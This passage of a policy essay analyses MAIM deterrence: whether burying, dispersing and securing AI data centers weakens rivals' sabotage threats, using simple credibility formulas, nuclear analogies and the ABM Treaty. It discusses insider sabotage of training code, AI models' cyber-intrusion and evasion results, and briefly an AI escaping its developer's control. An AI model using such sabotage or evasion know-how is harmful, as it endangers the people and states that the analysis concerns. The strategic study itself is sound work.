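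Dispersal limits the harm that some employees can do. A technician at one of fifty equal sites can damage about 2% of the project's chips. But fifty sites need more technicians than one campus does, so a foreign intelligence service has more people to approach. The researchers and engineers who write the training software are a much smaller group, and their code runs at every site. Spreading the sites out or building them underground would not protect the project from a saboteur in this group.

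The state could screen these people more strictly and require a second person to approve every important change. Both measures would slow research somewhat, and strict screening would exclude some talented people. If an insider were discovered, the investigation could do further harm by keeping trusted colleagues from their work. Nobody can confidently estimate how long the disruption would last, but a project with copies of its model and more than one expert in each part of the system would probably recover in months.

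### Cutting off the chips

A buried data center needs as many chips as one on the surface, and a project spread across several sites needs more because it trains less efficiently. Iran again offers a precedent for cutting off supplies. Albright and colleagues wrote that foreign efforts to disrupt Iran's illegal purchases significantly slowed its centrifuge program, with little harm to bystanders.

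A supply cut does nothing to chips that are already installed, so its effect depends on when it happens. If a state expected its compute to double every ten months, a complete cut would leave it with half the planned amount after ten months and a quarter after twenty. This would badly hurt a project that needed several more doublings, but would hardly affect one that already had enough chips for an intelligence recursion.

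One simulation of attacks on American and Chinese compute combined forecasts of chip growth with a model of how compute speeds up algorithmic progress to estimate how long attacks would delay superintelligence. Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's existing compute caused little delay, because growing chip production soon made up for the loss. Attacking the leading chip factories in Taiwan and China caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But attacking the factories worked best early, before governments had seen the powerful AI that might persuade them to take such a risk. It worked less well later because the defender had already installed most of the chips it needed.

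Attacking data centers and factories together remained useful for longer, and repeatedly destroying 90% of new compute worked better, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The defender could make up much of the lost time by taking over 90% of the country's surviving compute and giving it to the leading developer. This nearly canceled the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories. If the attacker had hit only the chip supply, the reallocation could leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

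The simulation study concluded that physical attacks on compute can delay a determined state but can't hold it back indefinitely. Such an attack would have to hit several dozen targets and would be almost infeasible for China, which would also damage its own access to imported chips.

These results assume that the defender keeps paying to rebuild and that algorithms keep improving quickly. Private investors might not want to replace data centers that a foreign power had just bombed, although a government could pay instead. The simulation covers only compute, so it doesn't test whether cyberattacks or economic pressure alone could deter a state. Since Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, they could still count a three-year delay as a success if governments used the time to negotiate.

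Supply cuts would be easier for the United States to impose than for China. The United States already restricts chip exports to China and could tighten the rules without attacking anyone, although China's growing chip production weakens this threat. China could withhold rare earths and other materials, but American companies would probably find substitutes for these more easily than China could replace advanced chips. To cut off most of the American chip supply quickly, China would have to blockade Taiwan or attack its chip factories, which could lead to a larger war than a strike on one data center would.

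### AI in attack and defense

The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberattacks were harder to prepare and easier to defend against than most people thought. Much of the difficulty came from the expert work each attack required, and AI can now do some of that work.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected network, in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median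 time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

An attack on a guarded AI project would be harder than the one on Zero Energy, which imitated an ordinary company's network rather than a training cluster. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, but a state could do the same with its own models.

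Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that AI has improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all its tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Covert sabotage may require weeks inside a network undetected, so the lack of progress on evasion matters more to MAIM than the improvement at breaking in. Newer models may do better, and evasion matters less to an attacker that is willing to be noticed.

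The state that MAIM is meant to stop would probably have the best AI, and could use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before a rival's weaker models found them. A saboteur needs only one flaw the defenders missed, but AI makes a thorough search easier for both sides.

American developers have not yet built the defenses such a project would need. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that reached this conclusion about data centers under construction in the United States. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also judges that AI data centers are not on track to withstand the most capable states. It adds that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or years. Companies can add some protections later, but building them in from the start is simpler and cheaper.

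Designs for much stronger security exist. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for running trained AI models. They would divide the system into isolated parts, use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says developers could build them now with proven technology. Users, however, would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. Thiergart (2026) offers a draft standard for the same level of protection in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but identifies remaining gaps and says closing them may require government involvement.

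RAND's design would suit a government that wanted a dependable model for emergencies or military planning. It would suit an intelligence recursion much less, because the AI systems doing the research would constantly change their software and train new models. A state could run many of these systems inside such facilities, but it would have to approve each new model before moving it in, and its training clusters would need separate protection. Skipping some of these checks would be faster, but it would give hackers and insiders a better chance of getting in.

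## Do hardening and dispersal make the threat empty, or make it larger?

Strong security on top of burial and dispersal would leave a rival with few cheap ways to stop an AI project. If developers learned to keep hackers and saboteurs out, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Critics doubt that missiles could do the job. Their objections add up to an argument with four premises:

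1. Protection lowers the chance that a limited attack works.
2. A threat to do something that will probably fail does not deter.
3. An attacker could restore the threat only by planning a much larger campaign.
4. Against a nuclear-armed state, such a campaign is too dangerous to threaten believably, and could be catastrophic if a government went through with it.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary from March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that there were too many targets to hit without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr later restated the argument, saying that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other obsessively, and the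 commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Wildeford and Delaney built on the commentary and added that the target can deter the maiming attack by threatening to retaliate or by making its project hard to damage. David Abecassis of MIRI worried more that deterrence could slide from denial to punishment.

The RAND objections seem to conflict, because a threat that nobody would carry out can't put anyone on a hair trigger. Whether the threat is empty or destabilizing depends on how much the attacker has at stake.

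### A test of credibility

In a simple model, a threat is credible when carrying it out would be worth the cost:

p × V > K

*p* is the chance that the attack prevents the outcome the attacker fears, *V* is the value of preventing it, and *K* is the expected loss from attacking, including the risk of escalation. The numbers in the table are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| Attack | p | K | Credible if V = 100? | Credible if V = 200? | V needed (K ÷ p) |
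|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on one exposed site | 0.8 | 25 | Yes (80 > 25) | Yes (160 > 25) | 31 |
| Limited strike on dispersed sites | 0.1 | 25 | No (10 < 25) | No (20 < 25) | 250 |
| Large campaign against dispersed sites | 0.6 | 90 | No (60 < 90) | Yes (120 > 90) | 150 |

If V is 100, the attacker can credibly threaten an exposed site but not dispersed chips. If V is 200, the threat remains credible after dispersal, but the attacker would have to carry out the large campaign. With these numbers, dispersal makes the threat empty when V is below 150 and larger when V is above 150.

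Against dispersed sites, a government desperate enough to attack would choose the large campaign over the limited strike. The limited strike breaks even when V is 250, but at that value the large campaign would leave the attacker ahead by 60 (0.6 × 250 − 90). The same is true for any numbers, as long as the large campaign is more likely to succeed and has the lower K ÷ p.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar formula for a nuclear first strike meant to destroy a rival's arsenal. If π is the chance of success, D the cost of the nuclear war that follows a failure, and I a fixed cost of acting, the strike is worthwhile only when its value exceeds:

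V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If I is 10 and D is 100, a successful strike has to be worth more than 37.5 to the attacker when the chance of success is 80%, and more than 1,000 when the chance is 10%. The threshold rises because an attacker with a lower chance of success wins less often and ends up in a war more often.

An attack on data centers is less attractive than this formula suggests. A successful nuclear first strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate, but a country that has lost its data centers still has its nuclear weapons. The attacker therefore risks nuclear war even if the attack works perfectly.

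### Why nuclear threats are easier to believe

Nuclear retaliation would also have terrible consequences, yet governments take the threat seriously. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make the nuclear threat believable and compare each with MAIM. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of hardening and dispersal.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Effect of protection |
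|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually, with no equivalent moment | Little |
| The victim can see missiles coming | Rivals may not see an AI project or may misjudge it | Makes projects harder to see |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace | Little |
| The victim's weapons survive a first strike | Unclear | Little |
| Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Maiming attacks may fail | Makes failure more likely |
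| Losing control of a nuclear weapon is unlikely | Developers could lose control of advanced AI | Little |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in terms of MAIM yet | Little |

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution or on surviving a first strike. But an attacker still has to find a project and damage it badly enough, and hardening and dispersal make both harder.

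In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Mueller argues that nuclear threats can work despite doubts about whether anyone would carry them out, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. For example, if an AI project offers its owner a gain of 100, a 5% chance of a war that does 2,000 worth of harm cancels the gain. A 5% chance of losing a few data centers would hardly matter. A state that threatens only to damage a rival's AI project can't rely on the size of the harm to make up for doubts about whether it would act.

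### From denial to punishment

The credibility test covers only the attacker's decision. The developer also has to find the threat painful enough to stop. Suppose it is certain that an attack will come. It will continue anyway if:

(1 − p) × G > C

*G* is what the developer gains if its project survives, and *C* is the harm the attack does to the developer apart from the loss of that gain. Suppose *G* is 100 and *C* is 25 for a limited strike. If the project depends on one exposed site and has a 0.2 chance of surviving, the expected gain is 20, which is less than *C*, so the developer stops. If the sites are dispersed and the chance is 0.9, the expected gain is 90, so the developer carries on.

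To stop the dispersed project, the attacker would have to raise the harm above 90. It could threaten to attack power grids, ports or military bases, or to start a general war. This is the shift to punishment that Abecassis expects, and a bigger gain makes it worse. If G were 1,000, the attacker would have to threaten harm of more than 900.

Low-cost attacks are credible but don't solve this problem. Mueller points out that denial depends on attacks being costly, since an attacker has little reason to forgo a low-cost one even if it will probably fail. A cyberattack with a 10% chance of success and a cost of 5 passes the credibility test at V = 100. Developers should therefore expect hacking however well they protect their data centers. But a developer that expects a 90% chance of surviving each attack has little reason to stop. The premise that a threat likely to fail does not deter is therefore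 mostly right, even though such an attack may still happen.

A government that calls off an intelligence recursion can keep its data centers and use them for ordinary AI services, whereas one that ignores the threat may lose equipment worth tens of billions of dollars. The RAND commentary's claim that a state loses its program whether it stops or suffers an attack is therefore too strong. It amounts to setting C at zero, in which case the developer would carry on unless it thought the attack was certain to succeed. For a single exposed campus, C is large enough to matter, but dispersal lowers it by limiting how much one strike can destroy.

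Abecassis sees another way MAIM could lead to threats of punishment. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of maiming to demand inspections. But a state that can't detect the forbidden activity without inspectors can't credibly threaten to attack in response to it. It would have to threaten something else to get inspectors in, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. Hidden data centers would make such threats more likely, because spies and satellites would find less.

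### When a delay is enough

The claim that only a large campaign would work assumes that the attacker wants to stop the project permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja don't require that much of MAIM, and a limited attack is more attractive if a delay is enough. Suppose a strike on a developer's biggest campuses has a 60% chance of causing a six-month delay, at a cost of 25. The strike is worth carrying out if the attacker values the delay at more than about 42 (25 ÷ 0.6). That is 42% of V when V is 100, but only 21% when V is 200.

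The delay helps a rival most when it is close behind. A six-month delay could have erased the whole American lead that Wildeford and Delaney described, provided China did not lose the same amount of time to retaliation. A country years behind would gain much less, unless it used the time to steal the leader's models or negotiate a joint slowdown.

Repeating the attack soon becomes expensive. Holding a project back for three years with six-month delays would take six successes, or about ten attempts if each has a 60% chance of success. At 25 per attempt, the total cost would be 250, more than V in either earlier case. The defender would also learn from each attack and move its chips to safer places. Barnett and Scher leave open whether repeated sabotage is feasible, and doubt that slow-moving governments will develop the methods in time.

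An attacker needs a large campaign to stop a determined state permanently by force. If a delay of a few months would change the outcome of the race or get negotiations started, a smaller attack might be enough, at least while the developer still depends on a few large campuses. Stealing the model could also remove part of the danger. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, described theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything.

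### How much a state would risk

MAIM's proponents have a strong reply to the claim that no state would dare launch a large attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state facing a rival's superintelligence would fear for its survival, so V would be much higher than in an ordinary dispute. They describe sabotage as self-defense against a bid for total power. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

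Nuclear war also threatens a state's survival, which limits how far this reply can go. Suppose the main cost of attacking is the risk *r* of a nuclear war. If being dominated by a rival would be exactly as bad as that war, the attack is worthwhile when:

p > r

If domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, the attack's chance of success (p) has to be more than twice the risk of nuclear war (r). A large campaign with a 60% chance of success would then make sense only if the risk of nuclear war were below 30%. With a 10% chance of success, the risk would have to be below 5%. Hardening and dispersal make the condition harder to meet, because they lower p and force the attacker into operations that raise r.

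Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons to think leaders have less at stake than MAIM's proponents suppose. He argues that even a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, could not reliably destroy another's nuclear forces. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and isolate its command systems from outside networks. A country with working nuclear weapons would remain very hard to conquer or blackmail, however rich and inventive its rival became.

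If Fearon is right, the fear of domination justifies taking much less risk. But nuclear weapons cannot deter an AI that has escaped its developer's control, so that danger would remain. His argument is also about what AGI can actually do, while leaders will decide whether to attack based on what they believe it can do. Mueller compares the possible mood in Beijing to that in Tokyo in 1941, when strategic desperation led Japan's government into a disastrous war.

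Leaders may also underestimate the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. It also argues that China or the United States is unlikely to go to war over seemingly harmless work by a nuclear-armed rival. This is a reasonable guess about the near future, but a government would have more reason to attack once AI had clearly begun to transform its rival's weapons or research.

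The developer can also lower V by reassuring its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such promises can ever be fully convincing, but partly convincing ones could be enough. In the earlier example, lowering V from 200 to 140 would make the large campaign not worthwhile. The same reduction would not protect an exposed site, which is worth attacking whenever V exceeds 31.

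### The risk of nuclear retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 Pentagon review of nuclear policy said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They conclude that China might hesitate to maim an American project even by hacking, and more so with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals, but to show that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it.

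The example supports the critics more, because it is a threat by a country that owns AI data centers against anyone who might attack them, and so it adds to K. The threat may not matter much for small attacks, because a nuclear response to a brief shutdown of one data center is hard to believe. Mueller expects that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though neither side could be sure where the limit was. He says that crippling the whole American AI sector would take more than a few "low-casualty pinpricks".

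Dispersal pushes an attacker toward this limit. A raid on three data centers might be seen as a limited act, especially if few people died, but hundreds of missiles aimed at sites across the country would look like the start of a general war.

Threatening to destroy the attacker's data centers in return might not be enough to deter it. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen in chess. A state losing the race would gladly give up its weaker AI program to eliminate the leader's. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable, which makes any war more dangerous.

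The premise about nuclear-armed states is therefore the strongest part of the critics' argument, although it doesn't rule out a large attack. Governments have seldom had to choose between a serious risk of nuclear war and what they saw as certain subjugation, and one that did face this choice might risk war.

### Two nuclear ways around protection

On the upper steps of Delaney's escalation ladder, an attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could defeat protection. A nuclear warhead exploding in or near the ground could collapse tunnels that conventional bombs can't reach. It could also contaminate a wide area, and the attacker would break a taboo on using nuclear weapons that has lasted since 1945.

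A high-altitude nuclear explosion would get around dispersal instead, because the attacker would not have to find any data centers. The explosion's gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below, and these electrons produce a powerful radio pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. From 400 kilometers up, the pulse reaches about 2,200 kilometers in every direction, so one explosion above the middle of the continental United States could affect nearly all of it.

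Delaney thinks that a few of these explosions could set American AI back by years and that American defenses probably couldn't stop them all. The physical effects are less certain. An American test at this height in 1962 put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern chips are more delicate, although a data center can protect them with metal shielding and filters on its power cables. The public grid would be much harder to protect.

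Even if the pulse had an 80% chance of stopping the AI project, it could also cut off power to hospitals and water systems across a continent. The United States would very probably regard it as a nuclear attack. If K were 1,000, V would have to exceed 1,250 (1,000 ÷ 0.8), more than six times the higher value in the earlier example. This option means a protected project isn't completely safe, but it doesn't give the attacker a threat it could use in an ordinary crisis.

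### Does uncertainty deter?

A developer can't be sure that its defenses will work, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity can help deterrence. They note that no country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but the possibility probably makes it more careful.

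In both examples, the uncertainty is about when the defender would act. Nobody doubts that the United States can deliver a nuclear weapon or that NATO can shoot down a drone. Hardening creates doubt about whether an attack would work, which could encourage the developer to proceed. If a developer thinks its buried site is equally likely to have a 10% or a 70% chance of being destroyed, it faces an average risk of 40%. That is worse for the developer than a known 10% risk, but much better than the 80% risk at an exposed site.

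The attacker is also uncertain whether the project is dangerous enough to justify an attack. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with 1949, when weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened. No similar sample could prove that a developer has crossed the threshold to superintelligence.

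If the attacker is only partly confident that the project is dangerous, the expected value of stopping it falls in proportion. Suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 200. The attacker would have to be at least 75% sure before launching the large campaign (150 ÷ 200), but only about 16% sure before striking one exposed site (31 ÷ 200). Both RAND objections can therefore be right. A weak suspicion is enough to justify attacking an exposed project, as in the commentary's warning about hair triggers, while attacking a dispersed one requires far better intelligence than the attacker is likely to have.

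Abecassis thinks that uncertainty could make leaders cautious or make them assume the worst. The Modern War Institute article similarly argues that uncertainty over the nuclear balance may speed up an arms race but also weaken the temptation to strike first. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor basis for MAIM, because the cautious governments it might deter are also the least likely to make a reckless bid for superintelligence.

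### Can small attacks signal a willingness to make larger ones?

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to doubts about credibility by arguing that a state doesn't need to convince its rival in advance that it would launch a large attack, because it can begin with small ones. If these fail to stop the project, they at least show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. Delaney agrees that gradual escalation could make Chinese warnings more believable, which matters because China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have also often failed to carry out their threats over the past decade.

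Such a signal works only if a less determined state would be unlikely to send it. Suppose American leaders think there is a 50% chance that China puts V at 200, high enough for a large campaign, and a 50% chance that it puts V at 100. A China with the higher value would launch an open attack on a data center's power supply 80% of the time, and a China with the lower value 20% of the time. After such an attack, the chance that China has the higher value is:

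(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Quiet hacking is much weaker evidence of resolve. If China would hack American AI companies 80% of the time whether its resolve was high or low, a 50% estimate that its resolve is high would stay at 50% after a hack. To show resolve, an attack has to be dangerous or expensive enough that a less worried government would avoid it. It also has to be traceable, since the victim can't learn how determined China is from an attack that might have come from Russia or a criminal group.

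Early attacks can also show that the attacker is weak. If hackers fail to slow a protected project and a missile strike destroys 5% of its chips, the developer learns that its rival is willing to attack and that its own defenses work. Gradual escalation provides evidence of the attacker's willingness to act but doesn't improve its ability. It is most useful when the attacker could clearly do serious damage and the developer doubts only whether it would. Hardening and dispersal make escalation much less useful because they give the developer reason to doubt the attacker's ability too.

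### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's review, one of the few attempts to put odds on the whole process, gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second of its three premises is that Chinese attacks cause such a delay, and on Delaney's own numbers the chance of that is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6), whether or not the United States gives in. The 25% is better understood as the chance that attacks cause a delay and also lead to an American retreat.

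The calculation also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best, where the threat deters without an attack. If the United States chose not to race for fear of Chinese sabotage, there would be no attack, and Delaney's second premise would fail. Delaney recognizes elsewhere in the review that expecting attacks could persuade American leaders not to race, at least openly. The threat is therefore more likely to slow AI than the formula suggests.

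Protection should lower the estimate because it would make both a six-month delay and an American retreat less likely. If protection cut the chance of that delay from 60% to 30%, and the chance of an American retreat from 60% to 40%, the total would fall to about 8% (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4). These lower figures are illustrative, and Delaney gives no separate estimate for a well-protected project.

A country can combine protection with a threat of severe retaliation. Delaney lists both among the policies for a United States that prefers racing over MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney also suggest concealing the state of American AI. Protection lowers p and the threat of retaliation raises K, which together make a peacetime attack much less attractive. But preparing these measures could provoke a rival to strike while the project is still exposed.

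An attack would be more likely if the two countries were already at war. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish after fighting had broken out over Taiwan. In the credibility test, K counts only the additional harm a government would suffer by attacking AI sites, and a government at war has already suffered much of the harm of escalation. If K for the large campaign fell from 90 to 40, the V needed to justify the campaign would fall from 150 to 67. A rival that would not attack dispersed data centers in peacetime could then find them worth attacking in a war that began for other reasons.

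## Could states stop each other from hardening and dispersing?

Digging a shelter takes years and satellites can watch it, so MAIM's proponents argue that states can deter rivals from protecting their AI projects in the first place, much as they would deter an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay went further, writing that a country could, without its rival's consent, threaten to maim any project that tried to build a large underground data center.

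In some respects, an excavation makes a better red line than a recursion. Both governments can see an excavation, whereas a recursion takes place inside computers and may begin gradually. A demand to stop digging is also a smaller one, because the state can keep using its chips, so a fairly modest threat might be enough. Dispersal is harder to detect while it is happening, because a company can move chips into an ordinary building within weeks.

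### Attacking an unfinished shelter

A cavern under construction has open entrances and expensive machinery outside. Saboteurs could damage the tunneling machines, hack the contractor, or tamper with power transformers before delivery. An attacker could collapse the entrances with ordinary missiles, without a bunker-buster like the GBU-57.

The drawback of bombing an empty cavern is that it destroys no chips. The owner loses some months of digging, while the attacker risks war about as much as it would by bombing a working data center in the same country.

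The illustrative figures used earlier for exposed and dispersed projects give a sense of how sure the attacker would have to be. If stopping a dangerous project is worth 100, striking it at an exposed site leaves the attacker ahead by 55 (0.8 × 100 − 25), while no attack on a protected one is worthwhile. Keeping the project exposed is therefore worth 55, but only if it later becomes dangerous. Suppose the chance of that is *q*, and that bombing the construction site costs 25 and is certain to stop the work. The attack is then worthwhile when:

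q × 55 > 25

The attacker would have to be more than 45% sure that the site would one day hold a dangerous project, or more than 24% sure if stopping such a project is worth 200. For quiet sabotage with a downside of 5, the thresholds would be only 9% and 5%, respectively. All these thresholds rise if the builder can repair the damage and carry on, which it usually could.

A state can therefore credibly threaten to sabotage construction on slight suspicion, but to credibly threaten to bomb it, the state would need good evidence that the project is dangerous, and that evidence is unlikely to exist until years later. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, the simulation of attacks on compute discussed earlier, found the same problem with early attacks on chip factories. It also predicts that an attack would push the victim to disperse its frontier projects into hardened facilities under military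 or intelligence oversight, which is what the attacker wanted to prevent.

Governments have sometimes attacked unfinished nuclear facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had any fuel, and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. Iraq then turned to secret uranium enrichment at several sites, though historians disagree about how far the raid changed its plans. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both dug deep command bunkers and built reinforced missile silos, and neither bombed the other's construction sites. There is little precedent for trying to forbid a nuclear-armed rival from building underground.

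### What hardening says about intent

Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting AI projects would reveal a state's intentions. If a rival refused demands for transparency and negotiation, then hardened its AI projects after milder forms of sabotage, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could consider stronger measures.

How much digging proves depends on how often states with no aggressive plans would also dig. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is planning a bid for dominance, and an 80% chance that it would bury its data centers if it were. If a peaceful state would bury them only 5% of the time, the sight of excavation raises the suspicion to:

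(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

If a peaceful state would bury them 40% of the time, the same excavation raises the probability only to 18%. On the earlier figures, bombing the construction site is justified at 64% but not at 18%.

The attacks of 2026 have made innocent explanations for hardening data centers much more plausible. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers and Ukraine's on Yandex's gave every owner near a war a reason to harden their buildings. A government might want to protect a large campus even if it only ran banking software and chatbots. The Emirati plan to put some data centers in the mountains followed attacks by Iran, and a rival can learn almost nothing from it about plans for superintelligence.

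Computer security is even harder to interpret. IAPS recommends a standard for AI data centers that would begin with today's best practices and later protect against sophisticated state attackers. Governments could require it when they buy computing services or license exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers. Delaney, by contrast, advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race to oppose developers pursuing the highest level of security, because rivals that can see into a project and hack it are less likely to bomb it. Few companies would accept that advice, since the same weaknesses would let criminals steal their models.

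Refusing inspection is much better evidence of hostile intent than hardening alone. A state worried about drones could pour concrete over its data centers and still let foreign inspectors see what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument includes a refusal of inspection, which makes it more reasonable than a rule that treats every underground data center as hostile. But a peaceful state might also refuse, because inspectors could steal trade secrets or learn where to aim an attack.

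The argument that protection takes resources away from research does not depend on a state's intent. Losing those resources would matter in a close race, but a state with a comfortable lead could spare them, and its rivals would also have to spend more on weapons and intelligence to keep up the threat.

### Dispersal for ordinary reasons

Companies already spread out their data centers to get electricity, land and permits, and to keep cloud services running when one center fails. A foreign analyst who saw twenty new data centers would have no reason to assume that their owner was preparing to withstand sabotage.

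It would be more suspicious if a developer hid who owned a site, kept each site just below a size that attracts attention, or bought spare transformers for several years. A company that wanted only cheap electricity would have little reason to do these things, and would normally advertise for customers and apply for permits under its own name. A government could imitate this normal behavior, though, by renting space in real commercial data centers.

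Commercial and military reasons for choosing a data center's location are also becoming harder to separate. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build frontier AI infrastructure is becoming a strategic decision as well as a commercial one. A company may build in another country because electricity is cheap there, and its government may approve because a rival would hesitate to bomb that country.

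Scattered chips are harder to destroy whatever their owner intended, so a state could become well protected without ever deciding to. This weakens the proponents' reply more than the difficulty of reading motives does. To prevent such dispersal, rivals would have to object to ordinary business decisions, such as building a data center next to a power plant with 300 megawatts to spare. The reader who defended MAIM recognized that keeping projects exposed could require cooperation, and suggested that states that valued mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their compute.

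### Using threats to obtain inspections

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts if a rival state let them in. David Abecassis of MIRI calls it circular to demand inspections by threatening a maiming attack, because the state making the threat needs the inspectors to detect the activity that would trigger the attack.

The objection is weaker for large excavations, because other states can see the rubble, substation and cooling plant without anyone's permission. They can therefore threaten to respond unless the owner opens the site, and the threat has a clear trigger. The circularity remains for dispersal and computer security, because satellites can't show whether an ordinary data center holds part of a scattered training run or whether its owner has tightened its computer security.

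The remaining option is to threaten a state's other assets, such as ordinary AI projects, to force transparency. Abecassis says that this appears to be unprecedented, that states have reason to resist blackmail, and that anything they disclosed under such pressure would need the closest scrutiny.

Nuclear diplomacy offers partial precedents. Economic sanctions helped push Iran to accept intrusive inspections in its 2015 nuclear agreement. In November 2002, Iraq readmitted inspectors under the threat of an American invasion. By the following March, they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, but the United States did not trust the result and invaded. A state that coerces another into accepting inspections may therefore still not believe what the inspectors find. Iran and Iraq were also far weaker than the countries pressuring them, which would not be true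 of China or the United States.

Abecassis would rather draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers, both of which are easier to monitor than an intelligence recursion. But a limit on concentration would give states a reason to spread out their chips, and MAIM works best when chips are kept together. Abecassis's aim is to stop advanced AI from being developed at all, so a state could not simply add this red line to MAIM.

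### The treaty that kept missile defenses small

The closest model for an agreement not to fortify is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defense against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but shut that system down in 1976 after only a few months of full operation.

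Both countries accepted vulnerability because building defenses looked worse. An attacker could overwhelm interceptors by adding warheads, usually for less than the interceptors cost, so defenses would have led to larger arsenals without making either population safe. A partial defense could also look like preparation for a first strike, because it might stop the few missiles the victim had left for retaliation even if it failed against a full attack.

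When American leaders proposed limits on missile defense at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons saved lives. Five years later, his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited them. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that governments might one day regard a fortified AI project as a threat.

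Each side checked the other mostly with its own satellites and other sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means". The treaty banned both sides from interfering with these or deliberately hiding their work from them. A joint commission discussed disputes. The treaty also restricted large radars because a nationwide defense needed them and they took years to build, so each side would have a long warning if the other tried to break the limits.

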